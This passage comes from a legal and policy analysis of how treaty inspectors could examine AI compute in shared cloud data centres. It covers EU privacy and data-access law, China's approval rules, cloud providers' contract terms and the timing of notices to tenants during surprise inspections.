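A lower court sided with the SRB, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in September 2025. It held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that whether coded data are personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify anyone. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that this regulation defines personal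 data the same way the GDPR does.

On this test, an inspectorate that received only a verdict for each numbered job, and couldn't obtain the list of names, would probably not hold personal data. Records for each account in Cluster B would be more likely to count as personal data. In Breyer (2016), the Court of Justice held that an internet address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of having the user identified. An inspectorate with a treaty right to demand customers' names would have such means even if it never used them. Giving up that right for bystander tenants could therefore protect them more than replacing their names with numbers.

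The provider can still match the numbers to people, so the records remain personal data for the provider, and it needs a legal basis to disclose them. In EDPS v SRB, the court directly settled only that the duty to tell people who receives their data is judged from the controller's viewpoint. It is less certain whether the GDPR's transfer rules apply when the recipient can't identify anyone, and a cautious provider would assume that they do.

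### Legal basis and transfer

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) sets out a two-step test for requests from authorities in third countries, meaning countries outside the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The provider needs a legal basis for the disclosure and a separate ground for the transfer abroad, and a foreign authority's request does not count as either.

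A legal obligation is the best fit among the GDPR's six legal bases for processing personal data, and a treaty can create one. If a treaty permits disclosure without requiring it, the provider could rely on a public-interest task recognized by EU or national law. The EDPB rules out contract performance and considers consent usually inappropriate when an authority exercises its powers. It accepts that vital interests could justify a disclosure in specific circumstances, and legitimate interests in exceptional ones, but neither of these two bases looks suitable for routine inspections affecting thousands of bystanders. Health data also need a justification under Article 9, such as a proportionate law that serves a substantial public interest.

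The transfer rules could apply to an inspection even if every file stays in the building, because the EDPB reads Article 48 as covering every way of making personal data accessible to a third country's authority. For example, an American official who read patients' names on a screen in Dublin could be receiving a transfer.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement between the requesting country and the EU or a member state. The agreement must also let foreign authorities approach companies directly. If it only arranges cooperation between governments, the provider should generally refer the inspectors to the national authority. A processor should follow the controller's instructions on how to respond.

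A provider may be able to lawfully answer a request that is unenforceable, since the EDPB treats enforceability and lawfulness as separate questions. The provider would need another legal basis and another ground for transferring the data. One possible ground is Article 49 of the GDPR, which allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, but it is an exception and poorly suited to continuous monitoring.

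Article 48 of the GDPR mentions only the courts and authorities of third countries. An inspectorate created by treaty would probably be an international organization, because the GDPR's definition includes any body that two or more countries set up by agreement. The transfer rules cover international organizations too, so the provider would still have to satisfy both steps.

### Who has to join the agreement

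A treaty between only the United States and China would not supply the missing legal basis for a data center in Ireland. A legal obligation under the GDPR has to come from EU law or a member state's law, and neither the EU nor Ireland would have accepted this treaty.

If Ireland joined the treaty without the EU, an Irish statute could require the provider to admit inspectors. But the obligation must bind the controller, and the controller here is the Spanish hospital, which is subject mainly to Spanish and EU law, so it is unclear whether the Irish statute would be enough for the hospital's files. The GDPR's preamble also lets member states make agreements on data transfers only if the agreements don't affect EU law and include appropriate protection for individuals. Much of the doubt would be removed if the EU itself joined.

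The agreement would also have to be legally binding. The EDPB cites a ruling that defines an agreement as any binding undertaking under international law, whatever its title. A binding exchange of letters could qualify, but a summit statement about sharing best practices would not.

In Privacy International (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applies when a government orders telecommunications companies to hand data to its security services, even though EU law leaves national security to national governments. An order to a cloud provider looks similar, so the ruling weakens any argument by a member state that AI inspections are exempt as a matter of national security.

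American officials could also have a hyperscaler's US headquarters request the records from its Irish subsidiary. The EDPB says Article 48 doesn't cover this route, but the subsidiary would still be making a transfer and would need a legal basis and a transfer ground.

### Code, weights and other nonpersonal data

Much of what an AI developer or game studio wants to protect is not personal data. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, covers nonpersonal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. It requires providers to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" to prevent foreign governments from accessing this data where that would conflict with EU or national law, according to the text in Prighter's *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*.

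As under the GDPR, an international agreement can make a foreign order enforceable. If there is no agreement and complying would risk breaking EU or national law, the provider may disclose the data only if the requesting country meets minimum rule-of-law standards, as CMS explains. The order must give reasons and be proportionate and specific, for example by showing a link to particular suspects. A court in the requesting country must be able to review the provider's objection and take account of interests that EU law protects.

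An order for one flagged tenant's chip records over 90 days might meet these conditions. A demand for the telemetry of all 1,500 tenants in Cluster C probably would not, because most are not suspected of anything. The conditions are hard to apply to an international inspectorate, which has no national courts. But the duty to prevent access covers "international" as well as third-country governmental access, so an agreement should state how the provider can challenge the inspectorate's orders.

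A provider can ask a national authority for an opinion on whether an order meets the conditions, and must do so if it thinks national security or defense interests are at stake. If it gets no answer within a month, it may refuse the order. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *International governmental access to data* that it helps providers obtain these opinions and that the rules do not restrict exchanges of data between companies. An inspectorate might therefore hire a private auditor, but if the auditor passed the data to a foreign government, that government would gain the access that Article 32 is meant to prevent.

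Many records contain both personal and non-personal data. For example, a training job's log may list chip speeds beside the name of the engineer who started it. If the provider can't separate the two, it has to satisfy both the GDPR and the Data Act. Keeping names out of machine logs would therefore make an inspection legally simpler.

### What the EU may change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending both laws as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, was due to settle its position in June 2026, but eight states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council agreed on a position on October 21, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the European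 Parliament had yet to agree on its own position, after which the two institutions would have to negotiate a final text.

The Commission had wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, but White reports that the member states kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), included a clarification for cases where someone passes coded data to a third party that can identify the people it describes. This would matter under the MIRI draft, because its technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received.

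The June draft kept the Data Act's rule on international agreements. The draft would extend Article 32 beyond cloud providers to some public bodies and other organizations that share data. It also listed criminal laws protecting a member state's essential security interests among the laws that foreign access might violate. If a member state made it a crime to disclose its defense ministry's data, providers would have a clearer reason to resist an order for that data.

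A change intended for tax authorities could be a useful model for AI inspections. The draft's preamble says tax cooperation agreements can justify transfers under the GDPR's public-interest exception even when they are periodic or automated. Member states would have to provide safeguards, and a transfer should not go ahead if the responsible authority finds that individuals' rights outweigh the public interest. The text covers only tax, but similar wording for an AI treaty could support regular reports from a data center.

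### China's approval requirement

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information. Both laws took effect in 2021. Serious violations of Article 36 can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspension of the business.

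Neither article says whether a treaty inspectorate is a law enforcement agency. An international body that only checks compliance might not count as one, but a body that includes American officials and can trigger sanctions might. Few providers would risk guessing wrong. Other Chinese rules, including those on state secrets and exports of "important data," could also apply to model weights or to a list of government customers.

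Both articles apply based on where the data are stored, regardless of the tenant's nationality, so they cover a German company's files in Shanghai but not a Chinese company's files in Ireland. Suppose the flagged tenant in Cluster C is a Shenzhen company that encrypts its data and keeps the keys in China. Inspectors on an Irish campus could obtain the encrypted files under Irish law, but the company might need Beijing's approval to send them the keys.

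The United States and China have solved a similar problem before. For more than a decade, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not fully inspect Chinese firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In a 2020 law, Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares. In August 2022 the board signed an agreement with Chinese regulators, and more than 30 of its staff spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two audit firms. Inspectors could see complete files, though some personal information was view-only. That December, the board announced that it had obtained full access.

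The case is encouraging, but the United States could make a strong threat, and the inspectors were examining accounts rather than AI models. If China joined an AI treaty but still approved each disclosure separately, it could block a visit by delaying approval. The treaty would need a standing approval that took effect as soon as inspectors issued a valid order.

### Files with immunity

Some governments have negotiated immunity for their data. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia stores copies of essential government databases in a data center in Luxembourg so that its government can keep functioning after a cyberattack or an invasion. Luxembourg treats the Estonian premises much like an embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and the equipment is immune from search and seizure.

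Estonia has this protection because Luxembourg agreed to it. A foreign ministry doesn't get it by renting ordinary servers from a hyperscaler. The ministry's strongest claim to protection may come from the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which makes a diplomatic mission's archives inviolable wherever they are. But that doesn't cover everything the ministry owns. In a 2018 case about a leaked American cable, the UK Supreme Court considered it important that nobody had shown the document came from the embassy in London. A ministry should therefore store its embassies' archives separately and label them.

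International organizations often have broader protection. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN's archives and documents inviolable wherever they are, and its property immune from search no matter who holds it. A provider in a country that has joined the convention would have good reason to refuse an inspector who asked for UN files. Other organizations' protection depends on their own agreements with the host state.

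A government could also train a forbidden model inside its data embassy and use the embassy's immunity to keep inspectors out. An AI treaty could leave immune storage alone but require states to keep AI chips elsewhere, and cap the room's power supply as a check. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a 50-kilowatt supply could run about 40 chips. At the rate assumed earlier, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only a week to perform 10²². Inspectors could therefore use a meter outside the room to enforce a high limit on operations without seeing any files.

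### Tenants from states outside the agreement

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party state without its consent. If Brazil had not joined an AI treaty, for example, the treaty could neither oblige Brazil to admit inspectors nor take away its existing immunities.

Brazilian companies would not gain a general exemption abroad. A Brazilian company that rents chips in Ireland is subject to Irish law there. Ireland can regulate those chips because it has authority over the data center, whatever treaties Brazil has signed, just as a foreign hotel owner has to admit the local fire inspector.

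The company's home country could still pass a law forbidding disclosure. France has had such a blocking statute since 1968, though the US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that it did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence. Courts elsewhere may also refuse to accept a foreign ban as a complete excuse, forcing the company to break one law or the other. Inspectors can reduce these conflicts by first asking for a result that the foreign law doesn't cover, such as whether the job exceeded the limit.

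### The hospital, the bank and the ministry

Suppose instead that the campus is in Ireland, and that Ireland, the EU, the United States and China have all joined the agreement. Inspectors still want to copy the storage system that Cluster A shares with the Spanish hospital. The agreement can now provide a legal basis and a ground for the transfer, but the disclosure must also be necessary and proportionate. Inspectors can't learn the size of Cluster A's job from patient files, so the provider should offer only the developer's part of the system. The case is harder if the hospital's doctors also use the model in Cluster B to summarize letters, because a random sample of that cluster's records could include a patient's diagnosis, and the inspectors could not know this before choosing the sample.

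A Dutch bank's files hold data about individual depositors, which the GDPR protects, and about corporate accounts, which is mostly nonpersonal data under the Data Act. A single table of payments may contain both. Even with a valid agreement, Article 32 of the Data Act allows the provider to disclose only the minimum that a reasonable reading of the request requires. If inspectors ask whether the bank's servers secretly contributed to Cluster A's training, network traffic totals and an equipment list would be a much better answer than the payment records.

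The foreign ministry belongs to a state that has not joined the treaty. The ministry can't stop inspectors from walking past its servers in Ireland, but it can claim immunity for its embassies' archives and perhaps for other government property. The provider must also follow the GDPR's rules for processors when it handles the ministry's files there, even though the ministry is outside the EU. If the provider can't separate the ministry's files from the evidence, the inspectorate must use another source or ask the ministry's government for consent.

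### Comparing the remedies

One of four ways to reduce these conflicts is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country or international organization protects personal data well enough to receive it.

| Remedy | Legal basis in the EU | Ground for transfer from the EU | Chinese approval | Immune files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty clause | Yes, if it binds the EU or the relevant member state | Yes, with enough safeguards | Yes, if China gives a standing approval | Only if the state or organization that owns them consents |
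| Adequacy decision | No | Yes, for personal data | No | No |
| Moving bystanders' data elsewhere | Not needed if inspectors never see them | Not needed for the inspection, though the move may itself be a transfer | May be needed to move data out of China | Avoids the conflict |
| Never collecting the data | Needed only for what the provider still processes | Probably not needed for a bare verdict | Less likely to be needed | Avoids most conflicts |

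Treaty clauses are the most effective way to resolve these conflicts, but courts may reject them. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that the EU could not conclude a planned agreement with Canada on airline passenger records in its existing form. Among other problems, Canada could have kept data on travelers after they left, even if nothing suggested that they posed a risk. An AI agreement would face similar objections if inspectors kept records on bystanders they had already cleared. The agreement should limit what data inspectors collect and whom they share it with, set a date for deletion, and give individuals a way to complain. The MIRI draft's rule on unfiltered sharing would be hard to reconcile with those limits.

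China has no adequacy decision, and the one for the United States covers companies that join a privacy program, not government inspectors. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements for the United States, in 2015 and 2020. An international inspectorate might have a better chance of getting an adequacy decision, since the Commission adopted its first one for an international organization, the European Patent Organisation, in July 2025.

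Moving data worked for SWIFT because it could separate European messages from the rest. The provider could likewise move the hospital's records to a building with no AI chips. Moving data would help less in Cluster B, because customers' prompts have to reach the chips that inspectors want to check. EU law also restricts member states from requiring nonpersonal data to stay on their territory, with an exception mainly for public security, and the Council's June draft would keep that restriction.

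Never collecting bystanders' data avoids the most conflicts, but Cankaya's design for checking inference depends on a year's archive of prompts and answers. In 2014 the Court of Justice annulled an EU law that made telecommunications companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years, even though those records did not include what people said. The Court has since allowed general retention for limited periods when a state faces a serious threat to national security, but a permanent archive of Cluster B's conversations would be hard to defend.

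Keeping records for less time would help, but if the provider deleted them after a day, inspectors would have to sample every day instead of every month. Over a year, they would open records from far more accounts.

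## Contracts and notice to customers

Even where the law allows an inspection, the cloud provider has promised its customers to limit who sees their data and to tell them about demands for it. AWS, Microsoft and Google wrote these promises mostly for demands from police and courts. The wording fits treaty inspectors badly, and keeping some of the promises to give notice would ruin a surprise inspection.

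### What the largest providers promise

Under its standard customer agreement, last revised on June 1, 2026, AWS may disclose a customer's content only as necessary to comply with the law or "a binding order of a governmental body" (AWS 2026). It must notify the customer of the order unless doing so would violate the law or an order. The agreement sets no deadline for this notice, and AWS may deliver it by posting on its website. The clause doesn't commit AWS to contest an order or to refer officials to the customer first. Since 2021, however, AWS has separately promised customers covered by the GDPR that it will challenge requests that are overbroad or conflict with EU law.

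AWS handles names, billing details and other account information under its privacy notice, which is looser than its terms for customers' files. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, AWS may disclose personal information when it decides that disclosure is reasonably necessary to enforce its terms or protect its operations. An inspectorate that wanted only the customer list would therefore meet less resistance than one that wanted files.

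Microsoft (2025) makes broader promises in its data protection addendum, which cover content, personal data and any other confidential customer information. When police demand data, Microsoft tries to refer the police to the customer, and it notifies the customer if the law compels it to disclose. When anyone else requests data, Microsoft promptly notifies the customer and rejects the request unless the law requires it to comply. If the request is valid, Microsoft tries to redirect it to the customer. In both cases, Microsoft does not notify the customer if the law forbids it.

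A treaty inspectorate is probably not law enforcement, so the second procedure would apply. Tenants might then hear about an inspection earlier than they would about a police search.

For personal data under the GDPR, Microsoft also promises to use "all lawful efforts" to challenge a legally deficient order, short of risking penalties such as contempt of court, and to disclose the minimum if it still has to disclose something. It offers to compensate people whose data it unlawfully discloses to a non-EU government, but only if the disclosure led to an official proceeding against them, so a patient whose record an inspector only read would get nothing under this clause.

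These terms come from the April 2025 edition. The May 2026 edition kept the promises about law enforcement, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). Microsoft (2026) released another edition in November.

Google (2019) agreed, in its terms for US government customers, to make commercially reasonable efforts to notify a customer before disclosing the customer's confidential information under legal process. It also agreed to follow the customer's reasonable requests to oppose disclosure. Google did not have to give notice if the law prohibited it or if someone was in danger of death or serious injury.

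Google also reviews each government request, tries to narrow overly broad requests, and advises governments to approach the customer first, according to its *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information*. That description applies to enterprise customers, which on Google's cloud platform means accounts that pay by offline invoice, so it doesn't cover a student who rents one chip with a credit card.

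Specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave earn most of their revenue from long contracts with a few large customers, which can negotiate their own terms. The developer in Cluster A could also negotiate its own terms with a hyperscaler. The standard terms matter most to small tenants in Clusters B and C, who have to accept what the provider offers.

### Whether an inspection order is binding

If the host country has a statute that requires providers to obey inspection orders, AWS could generally comply without breaking its promise. Its exception for complying with the law would apply no matter who sent the inspectors, so it wouldn't matter whether an international inspectorate is a "governmental body." Without a statute, the treaty may bind only governments. In that case, a letter from the inspectorate is only a request, and a provider that handed over content in response would breach its contract.

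Microsoft commits in its contract to make a legally required disclosure only if the law respects fundamental rights and is no broader than a democratic society needs. It could therefore cite the contract when resisting a sweeping inspection law, though a local court might not accept that as an excuse for refusing to comply.

If an AI statute copied the consent step in the US chemical inspection law, a cloud provider that consented to an inspection would be disclosing data voluntarily, which cloud contracts generally forbid. The provider would therefore have to refuse access to tenants' content until inspectors obtained a warrant. Negotiators who expect most visits to go ahead by consent should assume that inspections of shared clusters will usually need a warrant.

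Even a valid order could conflict with some of Microsoft's promises. Microsoft promises not to give any third party "direct, indirect, blanket, or unfettered access" to customers' data, and a permanent tap on decrypted traffic looks a lot like blanket access. It also promises not to provide data if it knows the recipient will use it for purposes other than those in the request. This second promise would be hard to reconcile with the unfiltered sharing in the MIRI draft.

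Even anonymous totals need a legal basis. Customers authorize Microsoft to compile statistics from their usage for billing, compensation, internal planning and financial reporting. Reports to an inspectorate aren't among those purposes, so Microsoft would probably want a law requiring them.

Preserving evidence can also conflict with a contract. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* commits the company to erasing data within 180 days after a customer deletes it. If European privacy law covers the data, only a European legal requirement excuses keeping it longer, so a preservation order from another country would not be enough. Visitors to Google's data centers also need managers' advance approval for the specific areas they will enter, so inspectors could not arrive unannounced unless a law overrode that procedure.

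A tenant would struggle to recover much money for a breach. AWS excludes liability for lost profits, the value of content, and unavailable services, and generally caps other damages at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. For a Cluster C tenant that rents 13 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each, the cap would be about $228,000. AWS also isn't liable for failures caused by government orders beyond its reasonable control. Customers of its US company have to bring claims individually, mostly in arbitration, so 1,500 tenants with small losses could not sue together. For customers in the EU, the liability limits don't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct.

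### What tenants owe to others

Many tenants hold data for people who never dealt with the cloud provider. Suppose the hospital group on the invented campus is American. Under US health privacy rules, the provider is the group's "business associate," even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. Their contract must bar the provider from disclosing records unless the contract permits it or disclosure is "required by law," which the rules define as a legal mandate that a court can enforce. An inspection warrant would qualify, but an inspectorate's informal request would not.

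If an inspector gets access to patient records without authority, it is presumed to be a breach under the rules unless the hospital or cloud provider can show a low probability that the information was compromised. To assess this, the hospital or provider considers who received the information and whether that person viewed or acquired it. The provider must tell the hospital within 60 days, and the hospital must tell the patients within 60 days. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, the hospital must also tell the news media. An American law enforcement official can ask for a delay to protect national security, but a foreign inspector can't.

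A lawyer who uses Cluster B to summarize a client's papers must make reasonable efforts to keep them confidential. The American Bar Association advised in 2018 that lawyers must tell current clients about a breach involving important confidential information. In Germany, doctors and lawyers who reveal secrets can face criminal charges. Microsoft has special terms for customers bound by professional secrecy, listed in *Standard amendmends to the Microsoft Customer Agreement* from the IT reseller Bechtle. Such terms don't bind inspectors, who are not parties to them.

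Banks owe their depositors confidentiality too, and they need early warning of outages. Since 2022, US rules have required companies that serve banks to notify those banks as soon as possible of any computer-security incident likely to disrupt service materially for at least four hours. It is unclear whether a freeze ordered by inspectors would count as such an incident, but a bank whose payments had stopped would need the warning either way.

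Export-controlled data may be the hardest case. Under US arms-export rules, letting a foreign citizen without US permanent residence see controlled technical data generally counts as an export, even inside the United States. If a missile-parts supplier rents chips in Cluster C and a Chinese inspector opens one of its drawings, that could be an unlicensed export to a country under a US arms embargo. The rules exempt data that stay encrypted from sender to recipient, but AI chips usually need readable data.

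AWS makes customers solely responsible for export compliance when using its services, though they would have no control over which files an inspector opened. Congress or the relevant agencies could create an exception for AI inspectors. The separate US export rules for commercial technology already have exceptions for IAEA safeguards and chemical weapons inspections. But an exception that let Chinese officials see missile drawings would have little chance of approval. It would be easier to keep such work out of clusters that inspectors might visit. Providers already sell separate environments for controlled work, and in July 2026 Google added one for Canada's controlled-goods rules.

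Government customers have duties to their citizens and to allies who share secrets with them. In an older post about requests for enterprise data, Google said that if one national government asked for another's data, it would redirect the request to the customer and object if necessary. Google had not identified any such request when it wrote the post. Under an AI treaty, the same conflict could arise at every shared data center where a foreign ministry rents servers.

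### Four ways to change the terms

The simplest change is a treaty-inspection clause, which would tell customers that inspectors may visit and under what conditions. AWS could add one almost immediately, because changes to its terms take effect when it posts them and customers accept them by continuing to use the service. Microsoft generally keeps its data protection terms fixed for the length of a subscription, so many of its customers would not be covered until they renewed. But it reserves the right to modify or withdraw a product in a country whose government imposes requirements that it believes conflict with those terms.

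With such a clause, a provider could agree to a limited inspection without breaking its contract, and cautious tenants could take their work elsewhere. But few small tenants would read the clause, and none could negotiate it. Their right to leave might not help much either. PPC Land makes this point about Microsoft's new AI subcontractors, which a customer can reject by canceling, though it might then lose its email and office software too. A tenant also can't waive its patients' rights by accepting a cloud contract. Lu argues that whether accepting terms of service counts as consent depends partly on how clear and specific the terms are, so a clear, specific clause could weaken the tenant's own constitutional objection to a search.

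The second option is a closed list of data that inspectors may receive. Lu describes a 2024 draft US rule that included such a list for foreign customers' AI training runs. Providers would have reported the training run and the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. A treaty list for bystanders could be much shorter, with only a random job number, a chip count, dates and a verdict.

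A closed list of permitted measurements lets a tenant judge the risk before signing. But a violator can also use it to learn which traces inspectors won't see, and it can become outdated. Inspectors may need a measurement that nobody considered, or researchers may find that a permitted one reveals more than expected, as happened with chip power readings. Providers could announce additions in advance, as they already do for subcontractors that will handle customer data. Google gives 30 days' notice of new subcontractors, and Microsoft gives six months, or 30 days if the subcontractor supports AI features.

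A third option is to write separate terms for large clusters. At a limit of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, these would apply to the developer in Cluster A and at most 57 tenants in Cluster C. These tenants could exceed the limit, and many can afford lawyers. Each would commit to keeping certain logs, running an agreed checking program and naming a contact inspectors could reach at any hour. In return, it could get dedicated servers and the right to be heard before anyone opened its content.

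A violator could avoid the large-cluster terms by splitting a job among small accounts, so the provider would still have to check for linked rentals. The terms would not help Cluster B's customers, who share chips. If the limit fell to 10²², all 1,500 tenants in Cluster C might have to sign them.

Finally, a statute could override existing contracts. It would apply to every customer at once and stop providers from competing for business by promising to resist inspectors. It could also protect providers from lawsuits, as the Stored Communications Act does when they follow a warrant or court order. The US Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts applies only to the states, so Congress has considerable freedom to do this.

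However, foreign courts may not accept an American statute as a defense. AWS customers in different countries contract with different Amazon companies, and their disputes may go to arbitrators in São Paulo, New Delhi or Zurich. A broad override would also remove protections that led some tenants to choose their provider.

A narrow statute is the best starting point, because a contract can't force an unwilling provider to admit inspectors. The closed list and the large-cluster terms could then limit what the statute exposes. An inspection clause alone would protect tenants the least. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, which would give providers time to add new terms as contracts come up for renewal.

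### Existing duties to give notice

A provider could owe several kinds of notice for the same inspection. The standard contractual clauses in the table are terms the European Commission has approved for sending personal data to countries without an adequacy decision.

| Source of the duty | Who tells whom | When | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS customer agreement | AWS tells the customer about an order for its content | No deadline | Notice would break the law or a binding order |
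| Microsoft addendum, for requests from anyone except law enforcement | Microsoft tells the customer about the request | Promptly after receiving it | The law forbids notice |
| GDPR, Article 28 | The processor tells the controller about an EU or national law that requires the disclosure | Before disclosing | That law forbids notice on important public-interest grounds |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The processor tells the controller about a breach, and the controller tells its regulator | Without undue delay; the controller has 72 hours where feasible | The regulator need not hear about a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk |
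| Standard contractual clauses, Clause 15 | The recipient abroad tells the sender and, where possible, the people concerned | Promptly after a binding request, or after learning that officials have direct access | Local law forbids notice, but the recipient must then seek a waiver |
| Data Act, Article 32 | The cloud provider tells the customer about a foreign authority's request | Before complying | The request serves law enforcement, for as long as secrecy is needed |

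The GDPR and the Data Act have different exceptions to the duty to notify customers. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a provider may withhold notice only if the EU or national law that requires the disclosure also forbids notice, so a secrecy order from a non-EU host country would not be enough. The Data Act's exception is for law enforcement, and a routine treaty visit may not qualify. A European law implementing the treaty should therefore state when a provider may delay notice, for how long, and who decides.

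### When an inspector's view counts as a breach

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorized disclosure of, or access to, personal data. If an inspector reads a record listed in an order that is valid under EU law, the access is authorized and there is no breach. If the inspector opens the hospital's folder, which the order doesn't mention, the provider should treat it as a breach even if nobody copied anything.

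It is harder to say whether a provider must notify the hospital when it obeys an order that is valid in the host country but unlawful under the GDPR. The provider could argue that its security worked because it granted the access deliberately. The hospital could reply that keeping data secure includes refusing unlawful demands. Google defines an incident as a breach of "Google's security," which slightly strengthens the provider's argument. But a foreign official has received confidential patient data either way, so a cautious provider would notify the hospital.

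Encryption can remove the need for some notices. If an inspector copies an encrypted disk but cannot get the key, the risk to patients may be low enough that the hospital does not have to notify its regulator. In a sealed room, a computer running only the agreed queries would be within the order, but if someone had programmed it to search for patients' names, that search would be unauthorized.

An inspection can stay secret even after a regulator is told about it, because the regulator can keep the report confidential. The GDPR lets countries pass laws that restrict notice to the affected individuals for reasons such as national security, but it has no such provision for the hospital's report to the regulator. A treaty should therefore leave that report unrestricted and regulate only the timing of wider notice.

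### Surprise visits

A provider cannot notify individual customers before an inspection and still keep it a surprise. If it warned all 1,500 tenants in Cluster C, it would warn the violator too. If it tried to warn only the bystanders, the violator could still get the notice by renting a single chip under another name.

A general notice at sign-up that inspections are possible costs almost nothing and doesn't reveal to a violator when one will happen. But a hospital that received this notice in 2026 would not know in 2028 whether an inspector had seen its files, or whether it had to notify its patients.

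With delayed individual notice, each affected tenant would learn of the visit after it ended. American wiretap law works roughly this way. People named in a wiretap order normally receive notice within 90 days after the surveillance ends, and the judge can decide whether to inform others whose conversations investigators recorded. But a delay with no firm end date can become permanent. Microsoft said in a 2016 lawsuit that it had received 2,576 secrecy orders with federal demands for customer data over 18 months, and that 1,752 of them had no end date. In 2017, the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit most such orders to a year or less.

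A narrower rule would notify only tenants whose content someone opened. This would avoid alarming thousands of people whose data the inspection never reached, but the provider or the inspectorate would have to report its own mistakes. A neutral custodian could hold the log of opened files and check it against the notices sent. The agreement would also have to specify whether a record counts as opened when a computer in a sealed room reads it. If it does, monthly samples of 3,000 records would require notices to about 33,000 of Cluster B's 200,000 accounts over a year, and daily samples would require notices to nearly all of them.

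The three kinds of notice work best together. All customers should get the general notice, tenants on inspected equipment should get a delayed notice, and those whose content was opened should get the details sooner.

### A timeline for Cluster C

Scher and colleagues use 12 hours as an example deadline for giving inspectors access. The timeline below applies that deadline to the flagged tenant with 400 chips in 50 dedicated servers. The other deadlines are suggestions and assume the law permits the delays.

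| Time | Event | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| When a tenant signs up | The contract takes effect | The tenant learns that inspections are possible and what inspectors may receive |
| Hour 0 | The provider receives the order | A few named employees, and an independent lawyer for the bystanders |
| Hour 1 | The provider has stopped deleting the flagged tenant's records and sent commitments to its logs | Nobody else |
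| Hour 12 | Inspectors reach the servers | The flagged tenant gets the order and can send a representative |
| During the visit | A bystander loses service | That bystander learns at once that officials ordered an interruption and when it should end |
| Within 72 hours of discovery | The provider finds that an inspector saw a bystander's content outside the order | That bystander learns what the inspector saw, when, and who else received it |
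| 7 days after the visit | The provider and inspectors have reconciled their logs | Tenants whose content inspectors or their computers opened under the order |
| 30 days after the visit | The delay expires unless a judge extends it | All other tenants on the inspected equipment |
| Every six months | The inspectorate publishes totals | The public learns the number of visits, affected tenants and accidental disclosures |

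The lawyer is most useful in the first 12 hours, when bystander customers can't argue for their own interests. If the order covered a storage system that also held the hospital's records, the lawyer could ask a judge to narrow the order before the inspectors arrived.

Suppose a log search at hour 20 displays the name of a Spanish hospital's patient. The provider has until hour 92 to tell the hospital. EU regulators generally count the controller's 72 hours from when the processor informs it, so the hospital's regulator might not hear about it until hour 164, almost a week after the order. The provider should therefore treat 72 hours as the limit and call the hospital the same day if it can.

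The flagged developer in Cluster A may lease clusters in several countries. Its staff at the other sites could hear about the first visit within minutes, so the inspectorate should serve all its orders at the same time.

In Cluster B, the provider runs the model and may itself be the suspect. If so, serving the order would warn the suspect at hour 0, even if the 200,000 accounts were not told. Twelve hours would be ample time to send evidence elsewhere, so inspectors would need either much faster access or meters and commitments in place before the order.
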